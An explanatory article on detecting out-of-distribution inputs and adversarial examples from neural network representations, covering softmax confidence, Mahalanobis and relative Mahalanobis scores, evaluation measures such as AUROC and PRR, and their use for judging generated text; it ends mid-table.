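# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples from neural network representations, and whether the same methods can judge generated text

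## What these detectors read and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers before producing an answer, and one large family of detectors compares those lists with the ones that normal data produce. These detectors flag an input if its numbers are far from the usual ones. A hospital might then send a flagged scan to a doctor instead of trusting the automatic diagnosis.

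Researchers have since applied the same scores to generated text, where whether an input is unlike the model's training data is a separate question from whether the model's output is good. A summariser trained on BBC news may summarise another publisher's article well, and a large language model can answer an ordinary question with a falsehood. Still, unfamiliar inputs and bad outputs sometimes occur together. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) gave CNN articles to a summariser they had trained on BBC articles, and a common failure was the useless summary "All images are copyrighted". Finding out how often the two coincide requires separate measures of how unfamiliar the input is and how good the output is.

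### Representations

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and outputs new ones. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. (Papers also write "features", "embedding" or "hidden state".)

Take an image classifier first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used a 34-layer network of the ResNet type, whose second-to-last layer turns a picture x into a vector f(x) of 512 numbers. The last layer computes one number per class from that vector, the logit z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

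P(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

So f(x) contains whatever the classifier uses to tell a cat from a truck. Earlier layers output many channels, each a grid of values, and Lee and colleagues average the values in each channel, which gives one vector per layer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. A 32-layer model therefore produces 640 vectors for a 20-token sentence, but a detector usually has to give the sentence one score. Ren and colleagues worked with encoder-decoder models, in which the encoder processes the source text and the decoder writes the output. They averaged the last-layer vectors over the source tokens to get an input representation, and over the output tokens to get an output representation.

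*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order for models such as Llama 3.1, which have no separate encoder, by scoring each token's vector and then averaging the scores. The order can change the result. If normal tokens centre on 0 along some direction, and a sentence has two tokens at +3 and −3, their average vector is at 0 and looks normal. But scoring each token first, by its squared distance from 0, gives 9 for both, so the sentence also scores 9. Other researchers keep only the first or last token's vector, though Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that the informative tokens vary with the task.

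### Normal, unfamiliar and altered inputs

In-distribution data come from the same source as the reference data, which define what counts as normal, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability mass falls where the reference distribution has almost none. Photographs of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals, but under the benchmark's convention a blurred photograph of a dog is not, because "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers working on text tend to count a change of source as OOD even when the task stays the same. For example, Ren and colleagues treat CNN articles as OOD for the BBC summariser, although both are news.

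OOD data are called "near" if they resemble the normal data and "far" if they plainly do not. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with a model trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes such as fish, flowers and vehicles. For this model, CIFAR-10, a related collection with classes such as airplanes, cats, deer and ships, is near OOD, and street-view pictures of house numbers are far OOD. For the BBC summariser, articles from other publishers are near, and Reddit stories and chat dialogues are far. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found sorting by meaning too ambiguous, so they put the datasets on which detectors did worse into the near group. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how they defined the groups.

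An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such alterations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. The best-known case, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change to its pixels. The method behind it takes one step:

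x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here J is the network's loss, a measure of its error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the error, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

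The altered panda photograph is closer to the original in pixel values than almost any other panda photograph is, so comparing pixels would do little to expose it. But the classifier computes its label from f(x), so if the label has changed, f(x) must have changed too. Detectors of adversarial examples rely on the new f(x) being in an unusual location.

### From representation to decision

To build most of these detectors, an engineer runs a reference set of normal examples through the network, records their representations, and fits a summary to them, such as a mean and a spread. Each new input gets an anomaly score S(x) that grows with the distance between its representation and that summary. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread. The detector flags the input if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen threshold.

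Choosing the threshold λ doesn't require abnormal data. One way is to score 1,000 normal examples not used for fitting, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set λ just above the 950th. About 95% of normal inputs will then pass. Measuring the share of abnormal inputs the detector catches at that threshold requires testing it on abnormal inputs.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor test of a detector because, if one input in a hundred is abnormal, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal inputs flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random abnormal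 input scores higher than a random normal one, which makes it easy to compute by hand.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one normal and one abnormal input, in which the abnormal input has the higher anomaly score. Suppose three normal inputs have scores of 1, 2 and 5, and three abnormal ones have 4, 7 and 9. The abnormal input scores higher in every pair except 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the AUROC. Fort and colleagues tried to pick out CIFAR-10 pictures from a mixture with CIFAR-100 themselves, and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96.

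The AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so many papers also report the detection rate at a fixed acceptance rate. They set λ so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and report the share of abnormal inputs caught. With the six scores above, accepting all the normal inputs means a threshold just above 5, which catches two of the three abnormal inputs. Papers also report a "false positive rate at 95%", but they define it in different ways. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) treats normal data as the positive class, so its rate is the share of abnormal inputs accepted when 95% of normal inputs pass. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD data as positive in their benchmark, so their rate is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the abnormal ones.

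Neither measure reflects how rare abnormal inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are abnormal, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most 10 abnormal inputs.

### The softmax baseline

The simplest detector needs no reference set. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's highest softmax probability, which is its confidence in its answer, and treated low values as suspicious. This number is badly off as a probability, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits mostly scored even higher, so ranking inputs by confidence still distinguished digits from that noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

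Zhang and colleagues later ran this baseline on their four benchmarks:

| Normal data | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 |

On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, so data that look less like the training images to a person are not reliably easier for this score to detect. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can also miss most out-of-distribution inputs. When Lee and colleagues showed house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.90 but detected only 32.5% of the house numbers at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

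Why would a classifier be confident about something so unlike its training data? Hein and colleagues proved that, for a very common kind of network, this is built in. The network's units output max(0, t), a function known as ReLU, and a network of such units cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since the regions are finite in number and convex, the point αx eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from there on

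z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls away from the others in proportion to α, and softmax turns the widening gap into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same v_k in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

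Pixel values are bounded, so α cannot grow without limit for real images and the theorem does not strictly cover them. Experiments suggest that classifiers can still be overconfident within those bounds. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the result back into the valid pixel range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of those images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra output class to the network in the right way prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

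Because of failures of this kind, Lee and colleagues measured distance in the representation f(x) instead of reading the softmax output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to both approaches, arguing that neither uncertainty nor distance in feature space is the same thing as being OOD. For example, a smudged digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should get low confidence even though it is a normal input.

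### Scoring a ranking by quality

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used softmax confidence to find the classifier's mistakes among normal inputs, a task closer to judging quality. It did well, with AUROCs of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. AUROC suits this task because a predicted label is either right or wrong, just as an input in a detection test is either normal or abnormal. Vazhentsev and colleagues use AUROC the same way for single factual claims.

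AUROC requires two classes, but the quality of a summary is a matter of degree. Ren and colleagues had three people rate each summary from 1 to 5 and took the median. Computing an AUROC from these ratings would mean deciding whether a 3 counts as good, and would lose the difference between a 4 and a 5. Kendall's tau keeps such differences by comparing every pair of texts. It is the number of pairs that the score and the ratings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, though versions differ in how they treat ties. The result ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking, through 0 for an unrelated one, to 1 for an identical one.

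Suppose four summaries A, B, C and D have ratings 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a score ranks them A, C, B, D from best to worst. The score and the ratings order five of the six pairs the same way and disagree on one, B and C. Tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Someone who runs a summariser mostly wants to know what the ranking is worth in use. In selective generation, a system shows its output only when the predicted quality is high enough, and the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures the benefit. Discard the outputs one by one, starting with the worst-scored, and track the average quality of those that remain. Then compare the area A under that curve with the area for random discarding and the area for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining output:

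PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

In the example, the average rating starts at 3, and random discarding is expected to leave it unchanged. Discarding by score removes D, then B, then C, which raises the average to 3.67, 3.5 and 5. The oracle order is D, C, B, which gives 3.67, 4.5 and 5. The gains over 3 add up to 3.17 for the score and 4.17 for the oracle, so the PRR is 0.76. Unlike tau, PRR depends on how much the misordered ratings differ. If C's rating were 3.9, close to B's 4, tau would still be 0.67 but the PRR would rise to 0.99.

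Published PRRs are not always comparable. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the curve over all possible rejection levels, while *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses only the first half, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of the outputs is rarely practical. In the example above, stopping after two of the four summaries would lower the PRR from 0.76 to 0.54. PRR is also largely independent of the model's overall quality, which *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives as its main reason for using it. A model whose outputs are mostly bad can therefore still have a high PRR if the score ranks them correctly.

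## Scoring features with a Gaussian

In 2018, Lee and colleagues published what is now the best-known detector that measures distance between representations. They fitted a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, to the representations of each class in the training data. A new input's score is its distance from the nearest class, and the network needs no retraining. The detection rates in their paper are now out of date, but the score is still a standard starting point. *MahaVar* (2026) builds a new detector on it, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it exactly as Lee and colleagues did.

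### Distance in units of spread

A Gaussian has a mean μ, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix V, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. (Papers usually write Σ for this matrix, but here Σ means a sum.) The diagonal entries of V are the variances of the individual numbers in the representation, and the other entries describe how pairs of numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a representation f from the mean is

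D² = (f − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f − μ)

If the features don't vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is easy to compute by hand. For each feature, you subtract the mean, square the result, and divide by that feature's variance, then you add up the results.

Suppose each representation has two numbers, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has 1.5²/0.25 = 9. Normal data hardly vary vertically, so the second point is three standard deviations from the centre while the first is one and a half, even though the second is half as far away in ordinary distance.

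The same formula also detects unusual combinations of values. Suppose both numbers have variance 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, and each of their numbers is one standard deviation from its mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 for (1, 1) but 10 for (1, −1), because normal data rarely combine a high first number with a low second one.

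Rotating the axes turns this case into the simpler one. For any V there is a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components, along which the data do not vary together. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the distance in terms of them:

D² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

Here y_i is how far the input lies from the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the normal data in that direction. When λ_i is small, even a small deviation has a large effect on the score.

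If the data are Gaussian, the formula also gives a threshold. Each term y_i²/λ_i is the square of an independent standard normal variable, and the sum of d such squares follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, the chance that a normal input's squared distance exceeds t is exp(−t/2), so 1% of normal inputs exceed −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. The point (0, 1.5), at 9, falls just below this threshold. About 1.1% of normal data would lie at least that far out, compared with 32% for the point (3, 0). With 512 dimensions, the average squared distance of normal data is 512 and the 1% threshold is about 589, so raw distances from networks of different widths are not comparable.

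Researchers usually set the threshold from the scores of normal examples rather than from the chi-squared distribution, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++*. Sjögren and Trygg (2021) did the same in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* because they thought the assumption of normality might be too strong. If the data have more extreme values than a Gaussian would, the chi-squared threshold flags more than 1% of normal inputs, but a threshold set from held-out data still works.

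### One mean per class and a shared spread

A trained classifier puts the representations of cats in one clump and those of trucks in another, so Lee and colleagues gave each class its own mean. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they passed the 50,000 training images through it and averaged the representations f(x_i) of the N_c images in each class c:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in c} f(x_i)

They then subtracted from each representation the mean of its own class, pooled what was left over all N images, and computed a single covariance matrix from it:

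V = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues negate this and call the result a confidence score, which only reverses the ranking.

To continue the example, suppose cats have mean (0, 0) and trucks have mean (10, 0), both with variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. A picture with representation (9, 1.5) has a squared distance of 81/4 + 9 = 29.25 from cats and 1/4 + 9 = 9.25 from trucks. Its score is the smaller distance, 9.25, which is slightly above the 1% threshold of 9.21. The representation is horizontally close to the truck mean, but truck representations do not usually lie that high.

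All classes share one covariance matrix V, partly because a single class may have too few examples to estimate its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix for 512 numbers has no inverse if it is estimated from only 500 examples, so a separate V for each class would leave the distance undefined. A shared V also makes distances to different classes comparable. The logarithm of a Gaussian's density is −D²/2 plus a constant that depends only on V. If V is the same for every class, the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance is also the one under which the input has the highest probability density, and the score ranks inputs by that density.

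### The derivation from softmax

The choice of a Gaussian needs some defence, since nobody trains a classifier to produce Gaussian representations. Lee and colleagues based theirs on Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that assumes each class is Gaussian and then applies Bayes' rule. If β_c is the share of class c in the data and D_c² is the squared distance to its mean, Bayes' rule gives

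P(c | f) = β_c exp(−D_c²/2) / Σ_k β_k exp(−D_k²/2)

Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

D_c² = fᵀV⁻¹f − 2 μ_cᵀV⁻¹f + μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c

The first term does not depend on the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every part of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax classifier with these weights and biases:

w_c = V⁻¹μ_c

b_c = −½ μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

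Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax output layer. From this, Lee and colleagues concluded that the representations in a trained softmax network "might" be Gaussian.

The term that cancels is also a good reason to use distance. Suppose the representation is a single number and there are two equally common classes, with means 0 and 2 and variance 1. For an input at 10, the formulas above give logits of 0 and 18, so the second class has a probability above 99.9999%. Yet the input is eight standard deviations from the nearest mean, a squared distance of 64. The probability can be this high for such an abnormal input because softmax depends on differences between the squared distances to the classes, and those differences can be large even when the input is far from every class.

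But the derivation runs in only one direction. Gaussian classes imply softmax-shaped outputs, and as Stanford's *cs229 ml notes* (2021) point out, the converse is false. Their counterexample is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts. If counts in two classes average λ₀ and λ₁, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a count k is

k · log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

This is linear in k, like the difference between two logits, so the class probabilities have the softmax form. But Poisson distributions are lopsided and their variance equals their mean, so the two classes are not Gaussian and have different variances.

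The same holds for many densities besides the Gaussian. Suppose the density of class c is h(f) · exp(w_c · f + a_c), where h is the same function for every class and a_c is a constant. Bayes' rule cancels h and leaves a softmax. Training a softmax layer therefore fits the ratios between the classes' densities but doesn't determine h, and the Gaussian is only one of infinitely many choices for it. A detector needs the right h, because h governs how quickly the data thin out away from the classes.

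As experimental support for the Gaussian, Lee and colleagues also classified images by the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the softmax layer. On CIFAR-10 their ResNet scored 94.1% by nearest mean and 93.6% by softmax. Switching from softmax to nearest mean lowered the accuracy of a DenseNet, another type of image classifier, from 77.6% to 74.0% on CIFAR-100, and that of an 18-layer ResNet from 68.7% to 63.3% on ImageNet. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence for a Gaussian, because it requires only that most images lie nearest to the right mean, which is also true of many non-Gaussian clusters.

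Müller and Hein tested the assumption more directly, on modern ImageNet classifiers. Vectors drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions tend to have similar lengths, where length means distance from the origin. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard normal numbers has a length of about 32, and 95% of such vectors have lengths between roughly 30.6 and 33.4, because high and low values average out. Müller and Hein drew samples from Gaussians fitted to the representations of a network called SwinV2-B. The samples varied little in length, but the real representations varied far more, both within classes and between them. After subtracting the class means, Müller and Hein also found many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

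They then checked whether the classes have the same covariance by measuring how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance along random directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a typical class's variance was off by about half. It was only 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, whose vector lengths were also roughly as predicted. The detector worked much better on that transformer. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it accepted 31.3% of the images in NINCO, an OOD collection, against 58.2% for SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier. The Gaussian assumption is roughly true of some networks and badly wrong for others, and the derivation can't be used to tell which.

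Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the shared covariance for a different reason. A softmax layer compares classes by inner products w_c · f, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. They suspected that the score works for reasons unrelated to the softmax argument, and tested this on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They first sorted the 512 principal components of its representations by variance, from highest to lowest. A simple classifier that used only the top nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, its accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

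The narrow directions, in which the representations vary least, were the useful ones for detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the representations, ignoring the classes, and used it to separate CIFAR-10 images from street-view house numbers. The AUROC was 0.939 both with all 512 directions and with only the 503 narrowest. Lee and colleagues' score, which uses ten class means, also had an AUROC of 0.939. When Kamoi and Kobayashi restricted that score to its own nine widest directions, the AUROC fell to 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of ordinary distance from the mean.

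So in this network, most of the detection comes from directions that barely matter for classification, which is hard to reconcile with a justification that starts from the classifier's output. The point (0, 1.5) in the earlier example shows how such directions can help detection. House numbers may deviate only slightly in a direction where normal images hardly vary, but dividing by the small variance makes the distance large.

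*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated the test on a range of newer vision models and found that the pattern does not hold for all of them. In one model, the narrow directions accounted for most of the detection performance. Some others came close to their best performance with a few wide directions, and still others needed nearly all of them.

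### Pre-processing and combining layers

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the plain distance. The first alters the input before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class ĉ, computes the gradient of the squared distance to that class with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D²_ĉ(x))

It then runs x̂ through the network and scores it instead of the original input. This step has the same form as the one-step adversarial attack, but it is meant to make the input look more normal. The step helps if it lowers the scores of normal inputs more than those of abnormal ones. Suppose a normal image scores 8 and an abnormal one scores 7, when the normal image should score lower. If the step lowers the normal image's score to 4 and the other's only to 6, the order becomes correct. Lee and colleagues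 don't prove that the scores of normal inputs must fall more, and rely on experiments to show that the separation improves.

The idea of perturbing the input came from ODIN, an earlier detector that works on softmax probabilities. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, which can be as high as 1,000, and changes the pixels slightly to raise the probability of the predicted class. Lee and colleagues also changed the pixels slightly, but to reduce the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

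The second technique uses more of the network. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, distances computed at earlier layers often detected abnormal images better than distances at the last one. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted class means and a covariance matrix at the end of every block of layers, computed a confidence score M_ℓ at each, and added them up with weights α_ℓ:

M(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

The weights come from logistic regression, which is trained to separate normal from abnormal examples. A layer whose scores are useless should get a weight near zero. When the detector uses both techniques, it repeats the pixel step for each layer, so each input requires several extra passes through the network.

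Their ablation, an experiment that adds the techniques separately and together, used the 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as OOD:

| Detector | House numbers caught, accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Distance with pre-processing | 92.3% | 0.983 |
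| Distance with combined layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Distance with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance is clearly better than softmax confidence, but it still misses 45.5% of the house numbers and does much worse than ODIN. Either addition alone brings the detection rate above 90%. Their effects largely overlap, since each adds about 37 percentage points by itself and the two together add 42.

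The plain distance has no settings to choose, so its 54.5% is the only distance result in the table that required no examples of the data the detector was supposed to find. Pre-processing requires a step size ε, which Lee and colleagues picked from eleven values between 0 and 0.2, and combining layers requires the weights α_ℓ. They chose both using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images of house numbers, which they kept apart from the test images. ODIN's settings were chosen the same way.

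### What tuning contributed

A detector in use usually has to cope with abnormal inputs that its builders have never seen. Lee and colleagues recognised this and ran a second version of their experiments, in which they chose ε and the layer weights using adversarial images in place of OOD ones. Anyone can make adversarial images from normal data with the one-step attack, so this version requires no knowledge of what will turn up later. (They also used their score to detect adversarial images as such, with strong results on the four attacks they tried.)

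The table gives the full method's results on the ResNet under both kinds of tuning. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. Images from both were shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

| Normal data | OOD data | Softmax | Tuned on OOD samples | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 44.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
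| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

With CIFAR-100 as normal data, detection of house numbers falls from 91.9% to 41.9% when the method is tuned without OOD samples. The network, the training data and the formula are the same in both cases, so the 50-point drop comes from the choice of tuning examples. This contradicts the statement in Lee and colleagues' introduction that the method maintains its performance when tuned without OOD samples.

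Their claim holds up better across all the experiments. In 13 of the 18 combinations of network, normal data and OOD data, switching to adversarial images changed their method's detection rate by less than five points. For example, the rate for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 went from 90.8% to 89.6% on house numbers. ODIN's detection rate could also drop sharply. On the ResNet with CIFAR-100 and house numbers, it fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the softmax baseline. Lee and colleagues also say that their method does better without OOD samples than ODIN does with them. That is true in 15 of the 18 cases, and house numbers are the OOD data in all three exceptions.

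Tuning on real OOD samples can also work poorly if they are the wrong kind. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN was 0.982 after tuning on LSUN itself but 0.434 after tuning on house numbers. With the house-number tuning, the detector ranked LSUN's photographs of scenes as more normal than the CIFAR-100 images more often than not. The same change lowered the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.982 to 0.584. Tuning on TinyImageNet worked well on the other collections, with AUROCs of 0.984 on LSUN and 0.909 on house numbers. It is hard to see how an engineer could know in advance which collection to tune on.

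Sjögren and Trygg tested the method without using known OOD examples to set the weights. They used a single layer, kept the pre-processing, and reported the best step size for each experiment, which if anything favoured the method. On small pictures of clothing, it failed completely to detect images of random noise, and it also struggled with noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to the AUROC, was on average 0.24 below that of the detector they were proposing, while softmax confidence was only 0.06 below. The comparison is imperfect because they were promoting a rival method and, unlike Lee and colleagues, chose the nearest class by ordinary distance. But like the ablation, the results suggest that much of the 2018 performance came from the additions and their tuning.

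Müller and Hein report that researchers now use the simpler version, computing the distance only from the representation just before the logits, and describe the score as having no settings to tune. This version needs no OOD samples, but it also lacks the combination of layers that greatly improved the 2018 results. Its score depends entirely on the network's representation, and Janiak and colleagues found that it can do well on one pretrained model and fail on another.

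## Corrections and alternatives to the Gaussian score

The plain Gaussian score can be wrong even when the data are Gaussian, because it relies on a covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of examples. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. The squared distance divides by the variance in each direction, and a small sample underestimates the variance in the narrowest directions, which inflates the distance. With 1,000 reference examples, new in-distribution inputs have an average squared distance of about 1,050 instead of the expected 512. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the average is about 517, so the problem mostly affects small reference sets.

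Sjögren and Trygg avoid inverting the full matrix. They fit a flat surface along the directions in which the reference data vary most, and use an input's ordinary distance from that surface as its anomaly score. An input on the surface scores zero even if it is far from the reference data, so they also define a Mahalanobis distance within the surface.

A larger reference set doesn't help when vector lengths vary too much for a Gaussian, or when some directions add only noise to the distance. Which directions those are depends on the abnormal data.

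### Directions that help and directions that add noise

Kamoi and Kobayashi could detect house numbers using only the narrow directions, which barely matter for classification. If detection doesn't depend on what separates the classes, the class means should be unnecessary. Their results with a label-free score, the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all the training data, support this. With pre-processing, combined layers and tuning on the matching OOD data, its AUROC was within 0.01 of the original score's in all 18 combinations of network and data tested.

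They concluded that the Mahalanobis score uses different information from softmax confidence, so the two should work better together. They added ODIN, the softmax-based detector, to the label-free score. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned on house numbers, this raised the AUROC on LSUN's scene photographs from 0.881 to 0.969. But with CIFAR-100 as normal data, it lowered the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.564.

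House numbers are far OOD, and the pattern reversed on a near-OOD test. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD. (Ren also led the later study of BBC summaries, which applies the same fix to text.) The two collections differed clearly along the 120 widest directions and hardly at all along the rest. Using only the 76 widest directions gave an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.750 using all directions. The label-free score had an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing.

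Ren and colleagues suspect that the wide directions encode what an image shows, while the others encode features that both collections share. This explanation would also fit the earlier result, since images of house numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in much more than what they show.

### Subtracting a background distance

The number of directions to keep is hard to choose without examples of the abnormal data. Ren and colleagues instead keep them all and subtract a second distance, which cancels the directions that don't distinguish the classes. They fit one Gaussian per class as before, with means μ_c and a shared covariance V, and a background Gaussian to all the training data regardless of class, with mean μ_0 and covariance V_0. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

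R(x) = min_c D_c² − D_0²

where D_c² is the squared distance to class c, and D_0² is the squared distance to the background mean, computed with V_0.

This is a log-likelihood ratio in disguise. For a representation f with d numbers, the logarithms of the two Gaussian densities are

log p_c(f) = −½ D_c² − ½ log det V − (d/2) log 2π

log p_0(f) = −½ D_0² − ½ log det V_0 − (d/2) log 2π

Subtracting the second from the first gives

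log p_c(f) − log p_0(f) = −½ (D_c² − D_0²) + ½ log(det V_0 / det V)

The last term is the same for every input and class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An input has a low relative distance if some class Gaussian gives it a much higher density than the background does.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. In the first dimension, two normal classes have means of −1 and 1, abnormal inputs centre on −3 and 3, and the standard deviation is 0.25. The other 1,023 dimensions have mean 0 and the same spread for normal and abnormal inputs, so they don't help distinguish the two.

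Normal inputs have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their class mean, with a standard deviation of about 45. A typical abnormal input is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first dimension. That adds 64 to its squared distance, only a little more than the random variation from the other dimensions. The plain distance detected abnormal inputs with an AUROC of 0.831.

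In the 1,023 uninformative dimensions, the class and background Gaussians are almost identical, so their contributions cancel. In the first dimension, the background variance is 1.0625, the sum of 0.0625 within each class and 1 between the class means. An abnormal input at 3 therefore has a relative distance of 64 − 9/1.0625, or about 55.5, while a normal input at 1 has 0 − 1/1.0625, or about −0.9. The relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

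The correction requires only one more mean and covariance matrix from the same training data, and one more distance per input. Its benefit on real data depended heavily on how the network had been trained:

| Network | Normal and OOD data | Plain AUROC | Relative AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
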